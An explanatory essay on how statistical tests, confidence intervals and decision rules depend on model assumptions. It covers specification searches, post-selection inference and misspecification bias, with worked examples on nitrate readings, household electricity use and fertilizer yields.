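# When the statistical model is in doubt: specification searches, model-based inference and the limits of formal decision procedures

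## What tests, confidence intervals and decision rules promise, and on what condition

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about a population or a process from a limited set of observations. Its standard tools are the hypothesis test, the P-value, the confidence interval and the decision rule that minimises expected loss. These tools come with guarantees, for example that a test will reject a true hypothesis no more than 5% of the time, or that an interval will capture the true value 95% of the time. The mathematics behind the guarantees dates mostly from the first half of the twentieth century and is sound, but every proof assumes a description of how chance produced the data, and researchers often have little reason to think that description is right. Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about how much value the guarantees have in that case.

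### The model and the hypothesis

The description is called a statistical model. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) uses the term in a broad sense that is helpful here, to mean all the assumptions that go into computing a result. Some are mathematical, such as the shape of a distribution. Others are about conduct, such as that the subjects followed the protocol or that nobody picked this analysis for publication because of its result.

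The analyst usually picks one assumption to test, for instance that a treatment has no effect. This is the test hypothesis, and the model's other assumptions are the background assumptions. The analyst chooses this division, but the calculation uses all the assumptions in the same way.

One invented example illustrates all four tools. A waterworks laboratory measures the nitrate in a storage tank 25 times. The laboratory knows from long use of the instrument that single readings have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a reading from the average) of 10 milligrams per litre. The supplier says the water contains 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre, but the 25 readings average 54. Is the supplier's figure tenable, and should the waterworks dilute the water before releasing it?

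The usual model for repeated measurements like these is the one Spanos (2006) calls the simple Normal model in *Where do statistical models come from?* Each reading is the true value μ plus an error, and the errors are independent draws from one bell-shaped (normal) distribution centred on zero. The average of n readings is therefore also normally distributed around μ, with a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading. The standard deviation of the average is called the standard error. Here it is 10/√25 = 2, and everything below depends on it.

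This calculation already relies on several assumptions. Using a single μ assumes that the tank is well mixed and that its contents did not change between readings. Centring the errors on zero assumes that the instrument has no bias. Setting σ to 10 assumes that last year's value still holds. Dividing by √25 assumes that the errors are independent; if each reading partly repeats the error of the one before, 25 readings carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

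Some assumptions matter more than others. Lehmann (2008), in *On the history and use of some standard statistical models*, reports the statistician Henry Scheffé's finding that departures from normality do little harm to conclusions about a mean but are dangerous for conclusions about a variance. Lehmann adds that independence has received far less attention than normality. Even for means, however large the sample, there are distributions for which the t-test, the usual test when the spread has to be estimated, rejects a true hypothesis almost every time.

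### One average, four procedures

The P-value is the probability of an average at least as far from the model's prediction as the one observed, if every assumption in the model holds, including the supplier's figure of 50. The observed average of 54 is 4 units, or 2 standard errors, from that figure. Under the normal distribution, the probability of a distance at least that large in either direction is 0.046. This is not the probability that the supplier is right, because it is calculated on the assumption that he is.

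Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, gave up the hope that a test could show whether a particular hypothesis is true. They looked instead for rules of behaviour under which "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". Such a decision rule assigns an action to every possible dataset before anyone sees the data. It can reject a true hypothesis (an error of the first kind) or fail to reject a false one (an error of the second kind). The analyst limits the rate of errors of the first kind to some level α, then looks for the most powerful rule that meets this limit, where power is the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis.

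For the tank, with α at 0.05, the rule is to reject the supplier's figure of 50 if the average differs from it by more than 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 units. An average of 54 is just above the upper cutoff of 53.92, so it leads to rejection. If the true value were 56, the rule would reject the supplier's figure 85% of the time.

The test also requires two inputs from the investigator, α and the list of rival hypotheses against which the rule has power. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors, and so the choice of α, to the investigator. They compared it to Laplace's problem of how many votes in a court of judges should be needed to convict. They wrote Ω for the set of hypotheses "which in a particular problem we consider as admissible". In the tank problem, Ω contains the normal distributions with a spread of 10 and any centre. The 85% applies only to distributions in Ω, and no theorem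 determines which ones belong there.

A confidence interval contains every value of μ that the same test would not reject, here those from 50.08 to 57.92. Because the test rejects the true value in 5% of repeated samples, the interval contains it in the other 95%, a share called the coverage. Coverage describes the method, not any single interval. *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (Neyman, 1937) illustrates this with the average income of people living in London in 1935. That average is a fixed number, so it makes no practical sense to ask how probable it is that it lies between £100 and £300. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that misreadings of tests and intervals are widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

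Bayesian decision theory does put probabilities on μ. It needs a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believed before the readings, and a loss for each combination of action and true state. Suppose the analyst's prior is normal, centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 4. Bayes's theorem then weights the prior centre and the observed average by the inverse of their variances:

(50/16 + 54/4) / (1/16 + 1/4) = 53.2

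The updated distribution has a standard deviation of 1.79. Suppose diluting the water carries a loss of 1 unit, and releasing it carries a loss of 10 if the nitrate exceeds 55 and none otherwise. The probability that μ exceeds 55 is 0.16, so releasing the water has an expected loss of about 1.6, and the works should dilute. A colleague who trusts the supplier more, and whose prior therefore has a standard deviation of 2, gets an updated distribution centred on 52. The probability of exceeding 55 is then 0.017 and the expected loss from release is 0.17, so the colleague releases the water.

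Both analysts minimised expected loss using the same readings and the same normal model for those readings, known in Bayesian analysis as the likelihood. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) counts likelihoods, priors and loss functions among the things that encode assumptions, and *There are natural scores* (2021) places the prior among the background assumptions. Bayesian analysis adds to the assumptions that have to be right without removing any.

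### If the model holds, then

The coverage claim for the tank is that the method captures μ in 95% of repetitions if the readings are independent and normal, with centre μ and standard deviation 10, and if nobody chose the analysis for its result. The other promises are conditional in the same way. Greenland and Rafi (2019), in *To Aid Scientific Inference, Emphasize Unconditional Descriptions of Statistics*, define a valid P-value as one for which all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely when both the hypothesis and the background assumptions are correct. Rovetta (2026), in *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, describes models as "small fictional worlds". The analyst can work out how data and procedures would behave within such a world, but this does not show whether the model fits the laboratory.

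The output can look the same when the model is wrong. Suppose the technician calibrated the instrument once, before the first reading, and the calibration error shifts all 25 readings by the same amount, which varies between calibrations with a standard deviation of 3. The average then has a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), about 3.6, but the test still rejects the supplier's figure when the average is more than 3.92 away from it. If the supplier's figure is exactly right, the test now rejects it 28% of the time, and the "95%" interval covers the truth 72% of the time. The readings don't reveal the problem, because a common shift moves them all together and leaves their scatter at 10. The computer still prints a p-value of 0.046 and an interval of 50.08 to 57.92, just as it would if the calibration were perfect.

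In one sense the P-value also tests the background assumptions, since a failure in any of them can make it small. But Greenland and colleagues stress that a small P-value does not show which assumption failed. Greenland and Rafi cite an experiment in which neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light because of defective equipment. Nor does a large P-value show that the assumptions hold. A calibration error of −4 would have brought the tank's average down to 50 and made the supplier's figure look exactly right, whatever the water contained. The test and the interval both assume that the model holds, and neither measures how credible that assumption is.

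### Why the theory left the choice of model to others

Statistical theory depends heavily on models, but statisticians paid little attention to how to choose them until relatively late. Lehmann (1990), in *Model Specification*, observes that after R. A. Fisher laid out a framework for theoretical statistics in 1922, statisticians mainly derived procedures from an assumed model and studied the properties of those procedures.

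Fisher divided the work of statistics into specification (choosing the mathematical form of the population), estimation and distribution, and declared specification "entirely a matter for the practical statistician". Lehmann took this to mean that there could be no general theory of modelling and that each problem had to be considered separately. Fisher gave little advice on specification beyond keeping to forms that one knows how to handle and using more elaborate ones when there are more data. Spanos, an economist, thinks Lehmann's reading is warranted but incomplete. Fisher also expected statisticians to test the chosen form against the data afterwards, and he rated Karl Pearson's invention of a goodness-of-fit test above the family of curves that Pearson had devised.

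Neyman also separated finding a model from deducing rules from it. *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics* (Neyman, 1977) sets out three steps: establish that some relative frequencies in nature are stable, guess and then verify a chance mechanism that would produce them, and deduce from that mechanism rules for adjusting action to observation. Optimal tests belong to the last step. Neyman acknowledged that the first attempt to verify a mechanism generally fails, and that later findings supersede even the successes, as they did Mendel's original laws of inheritance. In his 1937 paper, physicists supply a model of radioactive decay with one unknown number, and the statistician estimates that number "upon the assumption that the mathematical model of the experiments is correct".

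Fisher and Neyman quarrelled bitterly, and *Models and Statistical Inference* traces the quarrel to conflicting views of what mathematical modelling is for. Yet both left the choice of model largely outside their formal methods. That is reasonable when someone else can supply the model, such as a physicist with a theory of decay. Nineteenth-century astronomers could also choose a model with some confidence, because they knew from long experience that their measurement errors followed the normal curve closely. Lehmann's history of the linear model (the simple Normal model extended to include explanatory variables) follows its spread from astronomy to agriculture and biology and then to the social sciences, with its assumptions becoming more questionable as new fields adopted it. Textbooks did not keep pace with this change. In *Statistical Methods*, which sold 237,000 copies over seven editions,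 George Snedecor told biologists that only they could judge whether their experiments met the required conditions, but he paid almost no attention to what those conditions were.

### Three ways for the condition to fail

Greenland (2023), in *Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, writes that formal decisions are "suspect if not misleading" when there are important sources of uncertainty about the models they rely on, and cites Edward Leamer's 1978 book on specification searches and a 2022 paper by Philip Stark. Greenland, an epidemiologist and statistician, does not dispute the theorems behind formal decision procedures, and argues that one kind of P-value remains useful under such doubt as a description of how well the data and model agree.

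The claim is limited to important doubts because no model is exactly true. The tank's readings, for example, cannot be exactly normal, if only because an instrument displays a limited number of digits. If any doubt were enough, the claim would count against every formal decision ever made, including the many that work well. Whether a doubt is important depends on how the model might fail, and three kinds of failure need separate treatment.

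The analyst may have used the data to choose the model. Suppose the technician notices two high readings, computes the average with and without them, repeats the calculation on a logarithmic scale, and reports the version with a P-value below 0.05. Each calculation assumes that its specification (the choice of variables, functional form and error distribution) was settled beforehand. The reported version may describe the tank correctly, but the assumption that the result played no part in its own selection is false. Greenland notes that comparing P-values from such a search with a preset cut-off produces error rates far above the stated ones. A reader who sees only the final version cannot detect the search.

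A model can also be wrong in a way the data do not reveal, even when the analyst chose it honestly in advance. Examples include the shared calibration error and an association between a drug and an illness that comes from a third factor nobody measured. Greenland and Rafi point out that even someone who has the complete data and knows exactly how the researchers collected them cannot use a test to settle whether such a factor is at work without further assumptions about how it relates to the measured variables.

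The model may also never have described the process at all. Suppose the 25 numbers were copied from published reports on 25 different water supplies, picked because they were to hand, instead of being readings from one tank. The software will still produce an average, a standard error and a P-value, but no instrument was varying around a fixed μ, and nobody drew the reports at random. Neyman warned in 1937 that conclusions about a population from a systematically selected sample are as a rule false and impossible to justify. Stark calls a model "ungrounded" when it has little or no scientific connection to what it is supposed to explain. With the faulty calibration, the interval still had a true coverage, which was 72% instead of 95%, but an interval computed from the copied numbers has none, because there is no repeatable process in which it could succeed or fail.

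## How choosing the model with the data breaks the stated error rates

As a graduate student at the University of Michigan in the late 1960s, Edward Leamer watched the economics faculty build a model of the national economy in the basement of their building. On the top floor, the same people taught econometrics, the statistical theory of economic data, as if economists always knew the model before they looked at the data. Leamer recalls in *Who Inspired the Leamer-Rosenthal Prizes?* that the basement work was largely a search for a model. In such a search, he writes, standard errors and t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) "lose their meaning well before you get to your 100th trial model".

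Leamer's 1978 book *Specification Searches* set out a theory of this practice. In a passage that Utrecht University reproduces, he defines specification searching as "the data-dependent process of selecting a statistical model". Economists usually called it data mining or fishing, both as insults. Leamer thought "mining" was apt, because miners know roughly what they are looking for before they dig, while someone fishing keeps whatever turns up. He argued that a search guided by judgment and purpose can find truths in a dataset. He also thought searching was unavoidable with nonexperimental data, because economists rarely know the right equation beforehand. He objected to reporting the result with formulas that assume no search took place.

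### Six reasons to search

Leamer sorted searches into six kinds by their purpose, because the purpose affects what the final numbers mean. Suppose an economist wants to know how household income affects electricity use (this example is not Leamer's).

In a hypothesis-testing search, the economist tries to find out which theory is true, for instance whether electricity use depends on this year's income or long-run income. The reported standard error assumes that the chosen theory is true, though the test may have picked the wrong one. Leamer also objected to using the 5% level at every sample size, because with a large enough sample the test will reject any exact hypothesis that is even slightly false.

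An interpretive search starts from data too weak to separate the effects of many related variables. For example, an economist who finds a negative income coefficient absurd drops variables until it turns positive. Nakamura, Nakamura and Duleep (1990), in *Alternative Approaches to Model Choice*, quote Leamer's remark that the standard procedure is to "search for constraints that yield 'acceptable' estimates". The final estimate mixes the data with the economist's beliefs, but its standard error is calculated as if all the precision came from the data. Leamer considered the mixing legitimate and wanted analysts to state their beliefs openly as a Bayesian prior, which works like an imaginary earlier dataset. He notes that some analysts can legitimately conclude from the same data that executions deter murder and others that they do not, because the analysts see the context differently.

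In a simplification search, the economist accepts the large equation but wants a smaller one that a power company can use. The small equation may forecast well, but a dropped variable may still have an effect. Intervals computed as if it had none are too narrow.

A proxy search is a search for the best measure of something unobserved. To measure a family's standard of living, the economist might try declared income, total spending and the average income of the neighbourhood. The proxy that fits best may do so by luck, and its coefficient describes the proxy, including any measurement errors, instead of the standard of living.

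In a data-selection search, the economist decides which observations to use, for example whether to leave out the year of an oil crisis. Leaving out observations because they fit badly makes the equation look more precise than it is.

Post-data model construction begins when an economist sees something in the data that nobody had thought of. For example, the worst-fitting households turn out to own electric cars, so the economist adds a variable for ownership. The data from those households are then used both to suggest the variable and as evidence for it. Leamer (1989) calls this double counting in *Planning, Criticism, and Revision*. *Cheating with (Recursive) Models* (2019) notes that he had already suggested a way to discount such evidence in 1974.

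### What repeated trials do to a 5% test

The damage is easiest to calculate when a researcher tries specifications in turn and stops at the first significant result. In the version that *The Certainty Bound* (2026) analyses, the researcher has m specifications. After each non-significant result, the researcher either publishes it, with probability q, or moves on to the next specification. If the tests are independent and there is no effect to find, the probability of ending with a false positive is

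α(1 − s^m)/(1 − s), where s = (1 − α)(1 − q).

With 20 specifications, an α of 0.05 and a researcher who publishes a non-significant result only after trying the whole list, the chance of reporting a false positive is 64%. If the researcher instead publishes each non-significant result half the time, it is 9.5%. Searching also raises the chance of detecting a real effect, but that chance starts higher and has less room to rise. If each test has 80% power, a significant result from a single test is 16 times as likely when the effect is real as when it is not. When the researcher searches through up to 20 specifications for a significant result, the ratio is only 1.6. The ratio approaches 1 as the number of specifications grows, so a significant result eventually provides almost no evidence about whether the effect exists. Specifications fitted to the same data usually overlap, so in practice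 the error rate climbs more slowly than these figures imply.

The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *Advice for a Young Economist at Heart* (2020) that the number that matters for error rates is how many comparisons a researcher could have made had the data been different, not how many regressions the researcher ran. An economist who looks at a plot and then runs one regression may have searched as much as someone who ran twenty. The comparisons that were never run matter because, as Leamer's 1989 paper explains, nobody can calculate an error rate without knowing how the analyst would have responded to every possible dataset.

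David Freedman's *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983) showed that searching for predictors can produce a convincing equation even when none of them is related to the outcome. He filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with independent random numbers and regressed the last column on the other 50. R² (the share of the outcome's variation that the equation accounts for) was 0.50, about what 50 useless predictors produce with 100 observations. The test of the whole equation gave a P-value of 0.53, and one coefficient was significant at the 5% level. Freedman then kept the 15 predictors that were significant at the 25% level and refitted the equation. R² fell to 0.36, but the P-value of the whole equation fell to 0.0005, and 6 of the 15 coefficients were now significant at the 5% level. The formulas for the second regression do not account for the 35 predictors that Freedman had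 discarded.

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, emphasise that the effect is strongest when there are nearly as many variables as observations. *Honest Confidence Intervals for the Error Variance in Stepwise Regression* describes a classroom example with 48 observations, one genuine predictor (the return on the S&P 500 share index) and 50 columns of noise. Stepwise regression, which adds or removes variables automatically according to their significance, produced an equation containing 16 of the noise variables, all with P-values below 0.025.

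### One dropped variable, worked through

A search need not be long to do harm. Suppose the economist has data on 100 households and considers only two specifications. Electricity use depends on income and on the floor area of the home:

use = β₁ × income + β₂ × area + error

Income and floor area each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The errors are normal with a known standard deviation of 1. The economist wants to estimate β₁, the effect of income at a given floor area. The economist fits the equation with both predictors and drops floor area if its z-score (the coefficient divided by its standard error) is between −1.96 and 1.96. Either way, the economist reports the usual 95% interval for income.

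With both predictors in the equation, each coefficient has a standard error of 1/√(100 × (1 − 0.9²)), or 0.229. If the true effect of floor area is twice that, 0.459, its z-score varies around 2 with a standard deviation of 1. In 48% of samples the z-score falls between −1.96 and 1.96, and the economist drops floor area.

Without floor area, the standard error of the income coefficient falls to 0.1. But richer households have larger homes, so the income coefficient in the short regression includes the effect of those homes. Its estimate centres on β₁ + 0.9 × 0.459, which is too high by 0.413, or 4.13 standard errors. The interval extends only 1.96 standard errors from the estimate, so it reaches β₁ only if the estimate falls at least 2.17 standard errors below its centre, which happens 1.5% of the time. The result of the test on floor area does not change the 1.5%, because the short regression's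 income estimate is independent of the long regression's floor-area estimate.

In the other 52% of samples the economist keeps floor area. The long regression's interval would miss β₁ in 5% of all samples, half with income estimates that are too high and half with estimates that are too low. The errors in the income and floor-area estimates have a correlation of −0.9, so when the income estimate is much too high, the floor-area estimate is almost always too low and the economist drops floor area. The remaining misses, with income estimates that are too low, make up 2.5% of all samples. The reported interval therefore covers β₁ with probability (0.516 − 0.025) + 0.484 × 0.015, or about 50%.

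The same calculation gives different answers for other effects of floor area:

| True effect of floor area, in standard errors | How often the economist drops it | Coverage after dropping it | Overall coverage of the "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 46% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 13% | 38% |
| 2 | 48% | 1.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 15% | almost 0 | 83% |

The economist cannot reliably correct the interval by estimating the effect of floor area and looking up the true coverage. The estimated z-score has a standard deviation of 1 at any sample size, so a single dataset cannot reliably distinguish an effect of 1.5 standard errors, where the coverage is 38%, from one of 3, where it is 83%. Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher (2006), in *Can One Estimate the Conditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, proved a general version of this. No estimate of the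 distribution after selection is accurate for all coefficients at once, however large the sample, though some become accurate as the sample grows if the true coefficients stay fixed. With 10,000 households the economist would almost never drop floor area if its effect were 0.459, but an effect of 0.046 would bring the coverage back to 50%.

### What the repairs restore

The simplest repair is to split the sample, choosing the specification on one part of the data and testing or estimating it on the other. Because the second part played no role in the choice, the usual error rates hold if the specification's assumptions do. If Freedman had refitted his 15 surviving predictors to 100 new rows of random numbers, he could have expected fewer than one to pass the 5% test, instead of the six that did. In simulations at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Clark ran an automated search on part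 of the data and found that most tests on the rest had roughly the right error rate. Splitting leaves a smaller sample for each task, and Ye, Ashley and Guerard add that where to split is arbitrary.

Splitting the sample lowers the coverage of the economist's interval for β₁. With 50 households for choosing the model and 50 for estimating it, the test on floor area has less power, so the economist drops floor area in 71% of samples. In those samples, the interval from the short regression covers β₁ only 17% of the time, which brings overall coverage down to about 40%. That interval does cover the short regression's own income coefficient 95% of the time, but this coefficient combines the effect of income with part of the effect of floor area.

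Preregistration means publishing the specification before seeing the data. Babyak (2004), writing for medical researchers, recommends fixing as much of the model as possible in advance, including the predictors, and keeping it small enough for the available data. Preregistration rules out an unreported search, but the published plan can still be bad. If the economist preregisters the regression with both predictors, coverage is 95%. If the economist preregisters the short regression, coverage is 1.5%. If the plan is to test floor area first and drop it when it is not significant, coverage is still 50%, even if the economist follows the plan exactly.

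Leamer's 1989 paper raises a different problem with plans: analysts make them only for the data they expect. He draws two scatterplots with identical t-statistics and R² but such different shapes that a straight line seems sensible for only one of them. An analyst who had planned to fit a line would be foolish to fit it to the other. He sees no exact way to correct for a revision that nobody could have planned, and suggests wider standard errors. He also thinks that publishing every step of a search is not enough, and calls it "transparency without accountability" when there is no way to adjust the conclusions.

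In *Valid Post-Selection Inference*, Richard Berk, Lawrence Brown and colleagues (2013) widen the intervals enough to allow for any search among the candidate specifications. They replace the multiplier of 1.96 with a larger one, chosen so that in 95% of samples the intervals for every coefficient in every candidate specification are all correct at once. The intervals then have at least 95% coverage whichever specification the analyst picks, and for whatever reason. For two predictors and a known error variance, the multiplier is at most 2.45. With p predictors, it can grow roughly in proportion to √p. The method still requires roughly normal errors and a sound estimate of their spread, and it changes what the interval is meant to cover. When the economist drops floor area, the target becomes the short regression's coefficient, β₁ + 0.413. Even with a multiplier of 2.45, the interval then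 covers β₁ itself less than 5% of the time.

These methods matter more as searching gets easier. Leamer observes that every advance from punch cards to personal computers increased the number of models that researchers estimate but don't report. Glaeser (2006), in *Researcher Incentives and Empirical Methods*, argues that economists should design methods that anticipate data mining rather than expect one another to give it up. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) presents such a method for searches by AI agents. The researcher fixes the scoring program and the sample split before the search begins, a log records every specification the agent tries, and a final holdout sample is kept out of the search. In the paper's forecasting study, one method with settings chosen on the search sample had an error 6% below the benchmark's on that sample but 2% above it on the holdout.

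A holdout of this kind checks prediction, which is enough for a forecaster, but good performance on it would not show that the economist's income coefficient is right. The short regression would predict electricity use in new households almost as well as the long one, with a squared prediction error only about 4% larger, because income carries most of the information about floor area.

### The case for disciplined searching

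Some econometricians think these warnings lead researchers to search too little. Hoover (2012), in *The Role of Hypothesis Testing in the Molding of Econometric Models*, uses an example by Søren Johansen to show the harm in not searching. The data are 100 simulated values of a series with a true average of 10, in which nine-tenths of each value carries over into the next. An analyst who assumes the observations are independent and never reconsiders gets a 95% interval from 8.69 to 9.59, and so rejects the correct value. One who notices the carry-over and adds it to the model gets a much wider interval, from 6.88 to 11.37, which contains 10. Hoover concludes that the harm from searching has to be weighed against the harm from using the wrong specification.

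Whether a search is worthwhile depends on how the researcher conducts it. In Michael Lovell's 1983 simulations, three simple procedures, including stepwise regression, selected irrelevant variables far more often than the nominal 5%, which damaged the reputation of searching among economists. David Hendry and colleagues at the London School of Economics developed a stricter method, general-to-specific search, which starts from an equation with all the candidate variables and removes the weakest one at a time. After each removal, the analyst tests the equation's assumptions and puts the variable back if the equation fails. In the automated version that Hoover describes, the program follows several paths of removal on two overlapping parts of the sample and keeps only the variables that remain in both.

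*Data mining reconsidered* (Hoover and Perez 1999) tested an algorithm of this kind on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of nine models patterned on Lovell's. Hoover reports that it avoided the large distortions Lovell had found. He and Perez later ran 12,000 simulations based on data for 107 countries, with 36 candidate variables, of which 0 to 14 mattered. The algorithm included irrelevant variables at or below the nominal 5% rate. It found the relevant ones nearly as often as a researcher who already knew the right specification and only had to test its coefficients.

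Leamer was unimpressed by the method and joked that it resembled "unwise" regression. Hansen (1999), in *Discussion of 'Data Mining Reconsidered'*, gave numerical evidence that simple information criteria, which score each model by its fit minus a penalty for its size, do at least as well as the elaborate algorithm. Spanos (2010) rejects these criteria. He argues that choosing the best-scoring model from a fixed list assumes that some model on the list is valid and ignores the relevant error rates.

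The simulations are good evidence that a careful search can find the right variables, but weaker evidence about the intervals a researcher reports afterwards. The economist with the electricity data also passes Hoover's test, because the rule keeps floor area in 52% of samples, exactly as often as someone who knew the right specification would find it significant. Yet the interval for income contains the true value only half the time, because the economist treats floor area's effect as zero in the 48% of samples where the rule drops it.

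Spanos (2000), in *Revisiting data mining*, argues that a search is harmless if the resulting claim has passed a severe test, meaning one the claim would very probably have failed if it were false. He compares a bad search to firing at a blank wall and painting a bull's-eye around the hole, which produces a perfect hit however poor the shot. Using the same data twice often prevents a severe test, but not always. In 1919 astronomers photographed stars during an eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the sun bends light. One set of photographs led them to suspect that the sun's heat had distorted the telescope's mirror, and they used the same photographs to confirm it. Spanos, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, accepts this because reliable methods could tell a distorted mirror from other causes. He takes the same view of using the data to test a model's assumptions.

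By Spanos's criterion, Freedman's second regression is worthless as evidence because predictors kept for their low P-values were likely to have low P-values again, whether or not they had any effect. The criterion is harder to apply when nobody can say how likely a false claim was to pass. Spanos says that searches are often a problem because they prevent anyone from estimating this even approximately.

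### When every candidate is wrong

Hoover supports his case for searching with a theorem by Halbert White. Under this theorem, a suitable set of specification tests will pick the correct specification from a fixed list with a probability approaching 1 as the sample grows and the tests become stricter. The theorem requires the correct specification to be on the list. Hoover and Perez's simulations met that condition because they generated the outcomes from variables that the algorithm could choose. Lehmann remarked in 1990 that the theory of model selection skips the step of deciding which models to choose from, and Spanos calls this a most insightful comment.

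If nobody recorded floor area, every specification the economist can try leaves it out, and the income estimate is again too high by 0.413. An estimate from a fresh sample of 100 households would be too high by the same amount on average, and so would one from a preregistered analysis. Intervals wide enough to allow for the search would still centre on the wrong value. Hendry's method would start from a general equation that also lacks floor area, and its tests of the error term would probably detect no problem. If income and floor area are jointly normal, the errors of the short regression are independent and normal with a constant spread, so they meet the model's assumptions.

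## Why more data does not remove error in the model

Sampling more households would not reduce the bias that arises because the economist has no record of floor area. Going from 100 households to 10,000 would cut the standard error of the income estimate from 0.1 to 0.01 but leave the bias of 0.413 unchanged. Leamer (1983) showed in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* how to include this kind of error in the calculation and why more data of the same kind cannot reduce it.

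### Fertilizer and light

Leamer imagines a farmer who notices that crops grow better under trees where birds roost, and concludes that bird droppings raise yields. A second farmer looks at the same data and credits the shade. If droppings and shade always occur together, the data cannot separate them. His formal example is milder. Fertilizer and light vary together to some extent, and nobody has measured the light. The yield Y of a plot depends on its fertilizer F, its light L and other influences U that are unrelated to the fertilizer:

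Y = α + βF + γL + U

The farmer wants to know β, the effect of fertilizer. Suppose that plots with fertilizer level F receive r₀ + r₁F of light on average. Putting this in place of L gives the average yield at each fertilizer level:

average Y = (α + γr₀) + (β + γr₁)F

A regression of yield on fertilizer alone therefore estimates β + γr₁ instead of β. The bias, γr₁, is the effect of light multiplied by the change in light per unit of fertilizer, and it does not depend on the number of plots. The same formula gave the bias of 0.413 in the electricity example (0.459 × 0.9).

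A researcher may believe that the bias is small but, as Leamer says, cannot sensibly treat it as exactly zero. Leamer represents this belief as a normal distribution for the bias, with mean zero and variance M. The estimate differs from β because of sampling error, which has variance S, and the bias. The two are independent, so the total variance is S + M. The estimate does not change, because a researcher who does not know the direction of the bias has no reason to adjust it either way.

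The sampling uncertainty, S, shrinks as the number of plots grows, but the misspecification uncertainty, M, stays the same because every plot shares the same bias and averaging cannot cancel it. In the waterworks example, S was the 2² in the sum 2² + 3², and M was the 3² from the faulty calibration. With 2,500 readings instead of 25, S would fall from 4 to 0.04, M would still be 9, and the "95%" interval would cover the true value about 10% of the time.

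Centring the bias on zero is sometimes a poor choice. The economist has good reason to think that leaving out floor area biases the income estimate upward, so the economist should lower the estimate as well as widen the interval.

### Why the data cannot reveal M

Suppose the regression of yield on fertilizer gives a slope of 0.5. The true effect of fertilizer could be 0.5 with no bias, 0.3 with a bias of 0.2, or zero with a bias of 0.5. All three predict the same average yield at every fertilizer level, and the same scatter around it if the remaining influences are normal. The data are therefore equally probable under each. A million plots would determine the sum of the effect and the bias almost exactly but would not show how to divide it. Leamer concludes that M is "a pure prior concept", which the researcher has to judge from outside the data.

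Leamer gives the example of measuring a coin. A roomful of volunteers measure its width with rulers, and their average is 1.325 millimetres with a standard error of 0.013. The investigator could halve the standard error by bringing in three more roomfuls of volunteers. Leamer calls this silly, because the rulers are already the main source of error, and recommends a micrometer. He gives no figure for the rulers' error, but suppose they share one with a standard deviation of 0.05 millimetres. The total uncertainty is then √(0.013² + 0.05²), or 0.052 millimetres, and the extra volunteers reduce it only to 0.050.

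A different kind of evidence can reduce this error more than further data of the same kind. If two studies have independent biases, each with variance M, the bias in their average has variance M/2. Leamer's example is the early evidence that cholesterol causes heart disease. The Japanese ate less cholesterol than Americans and had less heart disease, but the two countries differed in many other ways. Pigs on a high-cholesterol diet developed blocked arteries, but pigs may differ from people. There is little reason to expect these two weaknesses to bias the answer in the same direction, whereas a second comparison of Japan with America would repeat the faults of the first. Independence is also a judgment, however, and Leamer found few good examples in economics besides Milton Friedman's work on how households adjust their spending to long-run income. Leamer thought randomized experiments made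 M small but never quite zero.

### How a larger sample makes the interval worse

Suppose that 100 plots give a sampling standard deviation of 0.1, and that the bias also has a standard deviation of 0.1. The usual interval extends 1.96 × 0.1 on either side of the estimate, but the estimate's actual distance from β has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.141. The interval therefore covers β 83% of the time. More plots have the following effect:

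| Plots | Sampling standard deviation | Usual 95% interval | Interval using S + M | Coverage of the usual interval | Its coverage if the bias is exactly 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | ±0.196 | ±0.277 | 83% | 83% |
| 400 | 0.05 | ±0.098 | ±0.219 | 62% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | ±0.020 | ±0.197 | 15% | almost 0 |

More data improves the estimate, reducing its total standard deviation by 29%, from 0.141 in the first row to about 0.1005 in the last. But the usual interval becomes 90% narrower, so the researcher's stated confidence grows much faster than the estimate's accuracy. At 10,000 plots, a 5% test rejects the true value of β 85% of the time.

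The 15% coverage is an average over all the biases the researcher considers possible. It is above zero only because some of those biases are very close to zero. Any single study has one bias, and unless that bias is exactly zero, the coverage of the usual interval falls towards zero as the sample grows.

### The farmer's order

The wrong model can also lead to a bad decision. Leamer's farmer has tried two fertilizer levels, none and a fixed dose, and wants to choose the most profitable amount. If yield rises in a straight line, each additional kilogram of fertilizer brings in the same revenue, β times the price of the crop. The farmer should then buy no fertilizer if this revenue is less than the price of a kilogram, and an unlimited amount if it is more.

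Leamer expected readers to reject that answer. An economist might object that a huge order would drive up the price of fertilizer, or that a cautious farmer would limit the gamble. Leamer suspected that readers' real reason was simpler: "Plants don't grow in fertilizer alone." Yield must level off eventually, so a curve is more plausible than a straight line.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the curve. Unfertilized plots yield 4 tonnes per hectare and plots with 100 kilograms of fertilizer yield 6. The crop sells for $200 a tonne and fertilizer costs $1 a kilogram. These four equations all pass exactly through both yields:

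| Yield in tonnes per hectare | Most profitable dose in kilograms |
|---|---|
| 4 + 0.02F | unlimited |
| 4 + 0.025F − 0.00005F² | 200 |
| 4 + 0.03F − 0.0001F² | 125 |
| 4 + 0.04F − 0.0002F² | 87.5 |

If the farmer trusts the second equation but the fourth is true, the 200 kilograms of fertilizer produce 4 tonnes, the same as none, and the farmer has wasted $200 per hectare. A thousand more plots at the same two doses would measure the yields of 4 and 6 tonnes more precisely, but would not help determine which equation is true.

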